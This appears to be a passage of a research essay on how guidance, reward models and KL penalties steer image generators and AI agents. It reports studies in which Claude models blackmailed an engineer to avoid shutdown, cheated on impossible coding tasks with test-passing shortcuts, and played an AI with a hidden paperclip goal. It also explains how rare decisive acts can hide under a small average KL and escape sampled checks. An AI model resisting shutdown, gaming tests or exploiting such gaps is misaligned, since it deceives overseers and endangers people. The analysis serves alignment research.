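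For pictures of dogs, the far edge would hold the dogs that look least like anything else. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on simple data, where both kinds of guidance push samples away from the region in which the classifier is uncertain. The effect is similar to caricature, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes a face from other faces. Neither side in the argument about faces was quite right about strong guidance. It doesn't search for the highest classifier score, since every picture in the class can share that score, and it doesn't sample evenly from the realistic pictures that fit the prompt, because it misses most of them.

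(Chidambaram and colleagues number the weight as Ho and Salimans do, one lower than ω. All weights here are values of ω.)

### When the prior is slightly wrong

A real network estimates the score with some error. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any average error above zero, there are cases in which a large enough guidance weight almost always produces outputs that have zero probability under the training distribution. This is a worst-case result in one dimension. It shows that a low average error doesn't guarantee that samples stay within the training distribution, but an imperfect network won't necessarily fail.

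The weight that suffices in these cases grows roughly with √(log log(1/ε)), where ε is the average squared error. Ignoring constants and minor factors, cutting ε from one in a million to one in 10¹⁰⁰ raises that weight by less than 50%. So in the worst case, a more accurate network allows almost no extra guidance.

Under strong guidance, the noisy picture first moves past the edge of the class, and the score is supposed to pull it back as the noise falls. But the network saw almost no training examples out there, so its average error barely reflects how well it estimates the score in that region. If the estimate is wrong, the picture may never return. The prior, which the argument over fragile values treated as the safeguard against the evaluator's hidden errors, therefore has hidden errors of its own, and the evaluator pushes the picture to where they matter.

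Chidambaram and colleagues also tested guidance on real images. On handwritten digits, the best-looking results came at ω = 4, the largest weight they tried that didn't produce the swing and return. They then guided a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to generate tigers. Every pixel value stayed within the valid range up to ω = 5, but higher weights pushed some values outside it and made the images look odd. Two other classes already had invalid values at ω = 5, so a weight that works for one class can be too high for another.

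Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, found a related effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which works on a compressed representation of the picture. The numbers in that representation grow as the weight rises, which makes the colors oversaturated. In a simplified model, they prove that just outside a class the guided step can point toward less probable pictures, and that the region where this happens expands with the weight. The formula still includes the prior's term in each step, but the other term outweighs it.

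### The distribution that guidance does produce

Jiang and Ma worked out what the usual deterministic sampler produces if its scores are exact. In the notation used here, the result is

p(x) · p(c | x)^ω · exp(−½ ω(ω − 1) D(x))

up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. D(x) follows the sampler's path to the picture x and adds up the squared difference between the score with the label and the score without it, with each noise level weighted by how fast noise enters there. The extra factor disappears at ω = 0 and ω = 1. Above 1, it penalizes pictures whose paths cross regions where the two scores disagree strongly.

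They checked the formula on ten points arranged in a circle, with a label that made four neighboring points twice as likely as the rest. The tilted distribution gives those four equal probability. In 200,000 samples at ω = 9, the least common of the four appeared only a tenth as often as the most common. The formula predicted the overall distribution to within about two percentage points.

Jiang and Ma then raised the weight on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 captions of everyday photographs and a coarse eight-step sampler. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption.

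| Guidance weight ω | FID | Color saturation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.4 | 0.21 | 30.2 |
| 7 | 67.7 | 0.26 | 31.3 |
| 11 | 68.7 | 0.32 | 31.4 |
| 15 | 71.6 | 0.38 | 31.3 |
| 19 | 74.9 | 0.43 | 31.0 |
| 23 | 82.3 | 0.47 | 30.6 |
| Real photographs | | 0.33 | 30.6 |

Above a guidance weight of about 11, even the match to the caption gets worse, although guidance is meant to improve it. The pictures at a weight of 23 still fit their captions about as well as real photographs do. They have posterized colors and blurred boundaries, but they are far from the monster that Soares had in mind.

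Some of the damage also comes from how samplers spread guidance over the steps. When Jiang and Ma kept the total guidance the same but concentrated it at intermediate noise levels, FID at a weight of 23 fell to 74.5 and saturation returned to the level of real photographs. This supports Cannell's view that engineers can fix much of what goes wrong at high weights.

Guidance can also steer text generators, including some that resemble diffusion models and start from a fully masked passage, filling in the tokens step by step. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) shows that guidance samples the tilted distribution exactly if the passage has one token. In that case, if the classes don't overlap, guidance leaves each class's distribution unchanged at any weight, so samples don't drift toward an edge. With two tokens, guidance no longer samples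 the tilted distribution exactly in general.

KL-penalized training of an agent doesn't have this fault in principle, because it scores finished outputs and its optimum is the tilted distribution. This avoids one kind of distortion, but it also weakens the evidence from images, because the attractive pictures that people cite as proof of safe steering don't come from the tilted distribution that describes the ideal agent.

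### Classifiers that stop steering or steer wrongly

A classifier can also become overconfident too early. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025) found that standard classifiers often give near-perfect confidence to pictures that still lack fine detail. When confidence is that high, small changes to the picture barely affect the classifier's score, so its gradient vanishes and the remaining steps run almost unguided. In the paper's tests, the most confident quarter of samples stayed near full confidence for most of the process.

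This is a fairly harmless way to fail, but a reward model whose score has no ceiling needn't stop pushing in the same way.

An inaccurate classifier does more damage. Zhao and Schwing kept the prior and the starting noise fixed and changed only the classifier. With a poor one, many samples meant for one class ended up in the other even at ω = 1, and the prior didn't prevent this. They conclude that sufficiently misleading guidance can make the results arbitrarily bad.

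### Over-optimizing a reward for pictures

Reinforcement learning on image generators is a closer test of the agent's case than guidance is, since it often uses the same KL-penalized objective. Image researchers usually call over-optimization "reward hacking". It is common, and *PAST* (2026) describes it as unresolved.

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty. One of its rewards is GenEval, a program that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement. Both versions reached a GenEval score of 0.95, but the version without the penalty did worse on all five other measures of quality and preference, scoring 2.77 against 4.01 on one of them. When the reward was for legible text, the penalty lowered the text score only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.92, and again kept the other measures higher.

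With PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences, image quality did not appear to fall without the penalty, but the pictures lost their variety. *Flow-GRPO* suggests that quality seemed unaffected because PickScore overlaps with the measures used to check it. If so, those measures could have missed a real decline.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that models trained on GenEval alone learned to draw the right objects against missing or simplified backgrounds. The penalty slowed this, but when runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images had similar faults. Adding other rewards delayed the problem without removing it, and they still recommend stopping training early.

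These findings conflict, because *Flow-GRPO* also compared runs at equal reward and found a large difference. The evidence that a penalty can help is somewhat stronger, since *Flow-GRPO* reports measurements while Liang and colleagues describe what they saw. Both could be right about their own runs. In theory, the KL-penalized optimum departs less from the prior than any other policy with the same average reward, so a well-tuned run that comes close to it should keep more of what the reward doesn't measure. If training stops well short of the optimum, the penalty may only slow the same changes to the policy. *Flow-GRPO* tuned its penalty to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, which may be why the penalty helped there.

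The penalty also blocks improvements. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalizing only the tenth of pictures with the least trustworthy scores is enough to prevent over-optimization. A score is suspect when the reward model being optimized ranks a picture far higher than two other reward models do. This check is sensible and takes little compute, but it relies on the reward models making different mistakes.

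Different reward models often make the same mistakes. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates pictures token by token, on several rewards separately and on one combination. Every version produced structural faults such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The paper also tested reward models on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one structurally sound picture and one that people had marked as faulty. HPS, a widely used model of human preference, scored the sound picture higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. A model of aesthetic quality did so in 42%, and the best existing reward model in 68%.

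Hong and colleagues fixed a good part of this with little effort. They needed only about 200 example pictures to build a fault detector that chose correctly 80% of the time. On a benchmark of realism, the original Janus-Pro scored 0.36, training on HPS raised this to 0.45, and adding the detector raised it to 0.58. Their method is close to the retraining that Cannell proposed. The correction was easy because anyone can spot a fault like a third arm.

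### Pictures of things the model has rarely or never seen

One critic predicted that a model trained on everything except faces couldn't be guided to produce good faces. *REPA-G* (Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. It steered generators trained on ImageNet, where most photographs show a single main subject, toward the busier everyday scenes of another collection, COCO. Guidance pulled the generator's internal features toward those of a COCO photograph.

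The effect of guidance depended on how the generator organized its features. Guidance improved the best model's images, cutting the FID from 36 to between 4.6 and 6.1. That model had been trained to match the features of a separate vision system, so similar things had similar features. In a generator without this training, the same kind of guidance made the images worse, raising the FID from 45 to as much as 77.

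So guidance can take a generator well beyond its usual subjects, given a good internal map. But this was an easy test, because the guide was given a photograph of the target, and in its strongest form the method nearly reconstructs that photograph. A text-guided model also trained on ImageNet had an FID of 38 when it worked from written captions of COCO scenes instead. The vision system had also learned from a large and varied set of pictures, so the generator had indirect help from outside ImageNet. And ImageNet contains many people, even though few of its labels refer to them, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that has never seen a face.

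Much of what looks new in generated pictures is recombination. Sereyjol-Garros and colleagues could put a rabbit on a volcano by combining the features of a rabbit with those of a patch of lava, though they warn that combinations far from the training data may produce artifacts. *Distribution-Conditional Generation* (2025) states that dependence on training data limits truly novel concepts, and that most creative generation methods blend pairs of known ones. A model trained without human faces would still have learned eyes, noses and skin from animals, and might combine them into something close to a human face. Whether the result would pass as one probably depends on details that animals don't have.

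Pictures that are rare under the prior are easier to produce than pictures absent from it, but the penalty works against them. Under the tilted distribution, two pictures with equal scores keep the ratio of probabilities the prior gave them, so an excellent picture of an unusual kind stays rare. He and colleagues treat this as a defect. In a small test, they trained a model on data with several clusters, where one high-reward cluster was very rare in the original model. A strong penalty kept the reward from rising, and a weak one made the model collapse onto a few clusters. The model found the rare cluster only after they added a bonus for good outputs that differed from the others.

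This partly supports the objection that a prior keeps outputs realistic but loses unusual successes. But their full method reached every high-reward cluster, so the loss is avoidable. It did so partly by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one. That lets the model explore, but as with PPO's limit on each update, many small changes can add up to a large drift from the original data.

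### Why a bad picture does little harm

Image models produce distorted images when guidance is strong enough, and both the prior and the KL penalty can fail to prevent this. The models have a reputation for safety partly because people check the images. Someone choosing a guidance weight tries several, sees where the colors go wrong, and picks a lower one. Chidambaram and colleagues propose roughly this method as a rule, raising the weight as far as possible without distortion. The public sees images made at settings that have already passed such a test.

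A bad picture also takes only a few seconds to compute, and the user can delete it, with no further effect, and ask for another. Liang and colleagues tested an automated version of this, best-of-n sampling, which draws several pictures and keeps the one with the highest reward. On the larger of their two models, it beat steering a single picture with a learned estimate of the reward.

Lost variety is harder to see than some other failures, because each picture can still be fine. A user who asks for one picture of a street can't tell that the model has stopped drawing most kinds of street, and would notice only after asking for twenty. In the experiment with the circle, each sample landed on a legitimate point, and only counting the samples showed that some points had nearly vanished.

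An agent's developers can also tune its KL penalty by trial and error, as long as they can recognize a bad plan and stop it before it does damage. Fernandez came to think that a picture shows everything relevant, but a plan doesn't, and a person reading a bad plan may have no flaw as obvious as the third arm to look for.

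## Whether a record of human behavior shows what people endorse

An image prior makes pictures look realistic, and realism is most of what a user wants from a picture beyond the subject itself. A behavioral prior makes an agent's actions resemble what people do. People make errors, tell lies and do things they later regret, so an agent's action can be realistic and still be something nobody wants from it. Erdil said that imitation repeats human mistakes, but the problem also includes things people do on purpose, such as lying.

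Suppose a technician has to test twelve pumps by Friday evening and realizes at five o'clock that one is still untested. There is no time left to test it, so the technician copies last month's reading into the report and sends it.

This may be common. Suppose 60% of technicians in the same position copy the reading and 40% report the gap. A model that learns to predict technicians' behavior will learn those proportions, along with how often technicians forget a pump, which nobody chooses to do. Copying the reading is a choice, but not everyone would approve of it. The manager who wanted a complete report may be content not to know, while the customer who relies on the pump would be furious. The technician may wish they had reported the gap once Monday comes and they are rested, with nothing due.

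So people often choose to do this, and some approve of it, but the person who did it doesn't endorse it on reflection. The company's log contains only a plausible number, which looks the same as an honest reading.

### Why behavior alone can't settle what someone wants

Economists and AI researchers often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the version most common in AI. It assumes that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(k · U), where U is the expected utility of the choice and k measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (This is the tilted distribution again, with a prior that treats all options alike.)

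For the technicians, the formula gives

k · (U(copy) − U(report)) = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If k is 1, they prefer copying by 0.41 units of utility. If k is 0.1, they prefer it by 4.1 units but choose almost at random. If k is −1, they prefer reporting the gap by 0.41 units and tend to pick the option they like less. All three accounts fit the 60% exactly. A negative k seems implausible as a description of a whole life, but it can describe how some people act at the end of a work week.

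In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into the same behavior.

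Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this sort of ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose a sensible account of a person is changed so that everything the person wants is reversed, and the planner, which turns wants into actions, pursues the opposite of its goal. The two reversals cancel, so the behavior stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. Some absurd explanations may even be shorter than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and just carries out the behavior, or that the person wants exactly what they do at every moment and so never makes a mistake. A sensible explanation needs extra information because it also has to specify which acts were mistakes and how bad they were. The argument that sensible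 explanations are longer is mostly qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture.

People still judge each other's motives every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. One might be that a person who hides an act probably expects others to object to it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, would be sufficient. Their theorem rules out the idea that a big enough record of behavior would supply human values without anyone adding assumptions. It doesn't rule out the agents discussed here, because an agent with a separate evaluator never has to work out a reward function from behavior.

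Tan and colleagues doubt that preferences would be the right standard even if someone could infer them. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values can't be compared, so a person torn between a career and a sick parent may have no ranking for an observer to discover. Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences come in layers with different time horizons, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. The technician, for example, wanted to copy the reading on Friday but regretted it on Monday.

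Tan and colleagues would have AI systems follow standards that suit their social role, negotiated by the people affected. An inspector's standards require reporting a missed test, whatever the inspector feels at the time. These standards seem a better guide than the technician's preference on Friday, and perhaps than the regret on Monday, since the technician might have felt the opposite by then. But people would have to agree on the standards instead of inferring what someone endorses, and they disagree about what many roles require.

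### What people click on and what they say they want

Websites have relied on revealed preference on a large scale. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare them to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Their model leaves out the profit motive and assumes the website is run only to make its users better off, but its operators can observe only how long users stay.

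Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's benefit counts. Each item has a probability p of hooking the impulsive side, in which case the user automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item there is also a probability 1 − q that the reflective side will gain nothing more from further items.

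On average the user gets 1/(1 − q) worthwhile items and then sits through another p/(1 − p) before breaking away. If a worthwhile item is worth v, and any item costs W in time, the average benefit of a visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The table takes v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Worthwhile items | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
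| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.944 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| More gripping | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| More gripping still | 0.95 | 0.9 | 10 | 29 | −9 |

Making the content more worthwhile and making it more gripping both lengthen the average visit from 11 items to 19, but the first change nearly doubles the benefit to users while the second almost wipes it out. If a website keeps making its content more gripping, visits get longer until users who know their own weakness suddenly stop visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues still see behavior as evidence, which a website can interpret better with even a small amount of other data.

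Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected that kind of data on Twitter for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users to install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm had picked for each user. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

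The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the tweet writer's political opponents (by 0.24). Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So behavior and stated wishes roughly agreed on tweets in general but disagreed about political tweets, where the algorithm's selection was angriest.

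Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user said they wanted. Anger and partisanship fell, but users had mostly removed hostility toward their own side, and hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A quick survey answer is closer to endorsement than a click is, but still far from considered judgment, and what people want for themselves may not be what others would approve of. The study also covered a single moment and a sample younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

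The agents in the analogy use behavior as their prior, but Twitter used it as its evaluator, so the results are most directly a warning about training an agent's evaluator on clicks or how long people keep using the product.

### What language models take from their pretraining text

A language model's prior comes from text, which includes things people did and things they only imagined. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a case much like the technician's. Researchers at the company looked for patterns of activity inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words, then gave the model programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. The pattern for "desperate" grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked as the model considered cheating. It faded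 after the model wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but didn't work in general.

When the researchers artificially strengthened the model's "desperate" pattern, it cheated more, and when they strengthened the "calm" pattern, it cheated less. The model's written reasoning sometimes looked composed even when the "desperate" pattern was making it more likely to cheat. Anthropic says these patterns come largely from pretraining, although later training changes when they activate. Predicting what people write requires some knowledge of how desperate people behave, including their tendency to cut corners. Anthropic also says these findings don't show whether the model feels anything.

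Some of the conduct in the record comes from stories about machines. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. An AI that makes paperclips regardless of the harm is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training would have encouraged that goal, and they think the model was playing a familiar character.

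*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for more serious behavior. In tests set in fictional companies, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses. Kutasov and colleagues now think the models fell back on their pretraining prior, treating the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in such a story would. In one related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

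These are interpretations of finished models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the cause directly by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on different text. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. They had written synthetic documents about AIs in similar situations for only some scenarios.

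| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, scenarios with matching documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Removing text about AI reduced harmful choices, which suggests that models learn some bad conduct from ordinary web text. Adding more bad examples had little effect, and none on scenarios without matching documents. After both models received the same further training, the one trained on extra stories of bad AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do harm.

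*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment in an artificial setting where researchers controlled all the training data and varied the share of bad examples in pretraining. That share had little effect on how widely misbehavior spread after the model learned to misbehave on one easy task. This doesn't contradict Tice and colleagues, who measured how often models chose the harmful option in the first place, but it suggests that later training can spread misbehavior whatever the prior contains.

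### Powers that nobody has had

An agent may be able to do things no technician could, such as changing every copy of a pump's reading at once, including the customer's. The 40% of technicians who report the gap probably include some who care about honesty and some who fear an audit. The two groups behave alike as long as an audit might catch them, but they might behave very differently if nobody could ever find out. Since every technician in the record could have been caught, the record doesn't show how many belong to each group. This is a practical form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and more records of the same kind won't solve it. Asking the technicians isn't much better, since they have never had to decide what to do with no risk of being caught.

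Text about powerful AI covers such situations, but it records what writers imagined. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a concern from Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger that bad conduct could become far worse once models start to classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because the pretraining prior about such systems looks much more negative. If so, the behavioral prior would be least trustworthy for the most capable agents. Image generation has no close equivalent, because a picture of a creature that never existed only has to look convincing, and a painter's guess can do that as well as a photograph.

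### Asking for the conduct people endorse

A defender of the analogy can reply that pretraining text also contains apologies, court judgments, advice columns and novels in which the liar comes to grief. The model learns what people condemn along with what they do, so developers can condition on good conduct just as a user conditions an image generator on "malamute". By Bayes' rule,

p(act | endorsed) ∝ p(act) · p(endorsed | act)

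Suppose thoughtful readers would endorse copying the reading 5% of the time and reporting the gap 90% of the time. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for copying and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for reporting, so the conditioned agent reports the gap 92% of the time, although most technicians don't. A lot of bad behavior in the prior is therefore not a problem in itself, as long as good behavior is reasonably common too.

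The result depends on whose approval the label represents. If it represents a manager who approves of a copied reading 80% of the time and of an admitted gap 30% of the time, the same prior and formula produce an agent that copies the reading 80% of the time. Much of the approval recorded in text comes from people who didn't know the facts or had something to gain.

The experiments favor the defender more than this difficulty might suggest. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding documents about well-behaved AI worked much better than removing text about AI. Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude with stories of admirable AIs, and cut the blackmail rate in their tests from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

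Kutasov and colleagues also compared examples of good behavior with explanations of it. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI passed up a chance to do something unethical. This reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also discussed its values and reasons reduced it to about 3%. Conversations in which the AI advised a user on the user's own ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of examples 28 times larger, and the resulting model did better on a broader test of conduct. The model learned much less from records of good behavior alone than from records that also included the reasons for it.

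This is good evidence that conditioning can work for today's models, and it fits Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that someone has to supply normative assumptions. Anthropic wrote the principles, and its models rewrote the training conversations to match them. Without that rewriting, the misbehavior rate in the tests was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful conduct elsewhere.

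### Leaving values to the evaluator

Cannell would say that the values were always supposed to come from the evaluator. This answers the objection that behavioral priors contain bad behavior, but it means the prior offers less protection against a mistaken evaluator than intended.

Suppose an evaluator prefers complete reports and can't detect a copied reading, so it scores copying one point higher than admitting the gap. At β = 0.5, the tilted distribution raises copying from 60% to 92%, with a KL divergence of 0.26 nats. If a better evaluator scores honesty one point higher instead, honest reports rise from 40% to 83%, with a divergence of 0.39 nats. The penalty is larger for the improvement because honesty was the rarer behavior to begin with.

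A KL penalty discourages acts that people seldom commit. It probably makes an agent less likely to seize a power station, and that may be the protection that matters most to someone mainly worried about extinction. But it does little to prevent ordinary dishonesty, which is common in the prior and which an evaluator can easily reward by accident.

### Image generators also favor the conventional

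People's judgments of pictures are also poor evidence of what a user wants, which makes the contrast between pictures and conduct less sharp. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher, both when asked about image quality and, more strongly, when asked about aesthetic preference.

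Reward models trained on such rankings have the same bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and found that attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of five preference models. Generators tuned to score well on these models can produce an attractive face even when the user asks for an unattractive one.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the same kind of bias beyond faces. They wrote prompts that asked for things people usually dislike in a picture, such as clashing colors or poor lighting. Each reward model then scored a picture that followed the prompt and a conventional picture of the same scene. HPSv3, a recent version of the HPS preference model, gave the picture that followed the prompt the higher score 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Given a prompt for an angry face, it scored the angry face above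 a happy one only 19% of the time. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI images score between 10 and 15.

Guo and colleagues found that base generators followed these prompts reasonably well and that versions tuned for general appeal usually did worse, so the image prior doesn't seem to be the main cause. Part of the cause is how developers collect approval. HPSv3 was trained only on pairs of pictures about which raters almost all agreed, which removes most evidence of unusual taste. Ratings of an agent's conduct could have a similar bias if developers discard every case on which raters disagree.

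So image generators also substitute what people commonly like for what a particular person asked for, and they differ from agents in degree. The difference is large in practice, though, because the user's request is written in the prompt and other software can check the picture against it. On a set of cases where HPSv3 chose correctly 38% of the time, BLIP, an older model that only matches pictures to text, did so 96.5% of the time. Nothing in the technician's report allows a similar check, because a copied reading matches a request for a complete report just as well as a real one.

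## How a small average KL leaves room for a few decisive deviations

A KL penalty should work best against acts that people almost never commit, such as seizing a power station. But an agent has to seize the station only once and may take thousands of ordinary steps before and after, so its average divergence from the behavioral prior can be negligible.

### The price of an unlikely act

At each token, KL divergence measures, in nats, how much the agent's distribution over what comes next differs from the base policy's, given the same history. The total KL is the sum of these divergences over an episode, averaged over the episodes the agent produces. Observations add nothing to the total, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. The per-token KL is the total divided by the number of tokens.

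If the base policy brings about an event with probability p and the agent makes it certain, the agent's KL divergence from the base policy is at least ln(1/p) nats, or 6.9 nats for a 1-in-1,000 event. Asking an image generator for a malamute, when malamutes are one of 1,000 equally common classes, also shifts its output by 6.9 nats. In a picture with a million pixel values, that averages 0.000007 nats per value, even though the shift determines what the picture shows.

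An agent that makes ten choices that each had a 1% chance under the base policy, and otherwise follows the base policy, has a total KL of 46 nats, or 0.0046 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. Another agent could reach the same average with a slight bias at every token, by taking one side of a fifty-fifty choice just under 55% of the time. The base policy would make all ten of the first agent's unusual choices together only once in 10²⁰ attempts.

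An act costs much less if the agent commits it only occasionally. Raising its probability from p to q costs at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

| Prior probability | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Made certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

Raising the probability of an act from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 makes it 10,000 times as likely but adds only about 0.08 nats of KL. The increase is small because KL uses the logarithm of that factor, which is 9.2, and counts it only in the 1% of episodes where the agent commits the act. Over a thousand episodes, the agent would commit it about ten times.

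Developers could easily miss this. The usual way to estimate KL, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models, is to sample texts from the trained policy and add up how much more probable each token is under that policy than under the reference model. If developers sample 64 episodes, there is a 53% chance that none contains the act.

### Acts that a learned prior can't rule out

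The arithmetic so far assumes that the base policy's probabilities match people's behavior, but the base policy is only a model of people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the model and still diverge greatly from the people it represents. Suppose a technician would never forge a signature, but the model gives forgery a 1% chance. If the agent copies the model exactly, its divergence from the model is zero. The technician's divergence from the model is 0.01 nats, so the model is good by the standard used in training. The agent's divergence from the technician is infinite, because the agent sometimes forges a signature and the technician never does.

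A careful model has to leave some probability for acts absent from its data. If 1,000 technicians have all declined to forge a signature, Laplace's rule of succession, starting from a uniform prior, gives the next one about a 1-in-1,000 chance of forging it. An agent can then make forgery certain with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from that prediction. After a million refusals, the divergence is 13.8 nats, so a thousand times as much data only doubles it.

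Those technicians were all in the same situation. The record helps even less in a new situation, which is where Cohen and colleagues' main theorem applies. The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which starts with every computer program that could have produced the human actions observed so far. Each program gets a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The imitator updates these weights as evidence comes in and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

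The theorem concerns an agent that maximizes some utility function U and an event E that has never happened before. For any target v below the highest utility the agent could achieve, some policy exceeds v once E has happened and still stays close to the imitator. By the construction in the proof, its total KL from then on is less than 0.69 · L nats, where

L = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d

Each K term is the length in bits of the shortest program for a task. The three tasks are, in order, computing the utility, recognizing the event, and computing the target multiplied by ξ, the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers some code for planning. The formula includes neither the length of the episode nor the character of the people the imitator learned from.

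The proof compares pairs of programs. For any program that predicts technicians well, there is another that behaves identically until the clock first shows a certain date, then does whatever maximizes U. The second program is L bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^−L times the weight of the original. The two make identical predictions until that date, so earlier data can't change their relative weight. When the date arrives, at least a 2^−L share of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that switch to maximizing U. The imitator gives the switch at least that probability, so making the switch adds at most L bits (0.69 · L nats) to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator.

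More data helps only by ruling out simple events as the trigger, which must be something that has not happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that no one recorded.

The size of L matters in practice because it determines how much KL divergence the switch adds. If L were 20 bits, the switch would add 14 nats, but a planning program would hardly fit in 20 bits. At 1,000 bits it adds 693 nats, which any sensible limit on a short chat would prevent. For an agent that works for a million tokens, however, 693 nats averages only 0.0007 nats per token. The agent could also imitate people perfectly at first, adding no divergence, and then use the whole limit for the switch.

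Goals often carry over to new situations better than methods do. A person can recognize a won chess game or a cured patient without being able to predict the moves or the treatment. Likewise, an agent's evaluator may remain reliable in a new situation where its imitator does not, although sometimes both become unreliable and the agent can't identify what scores well.

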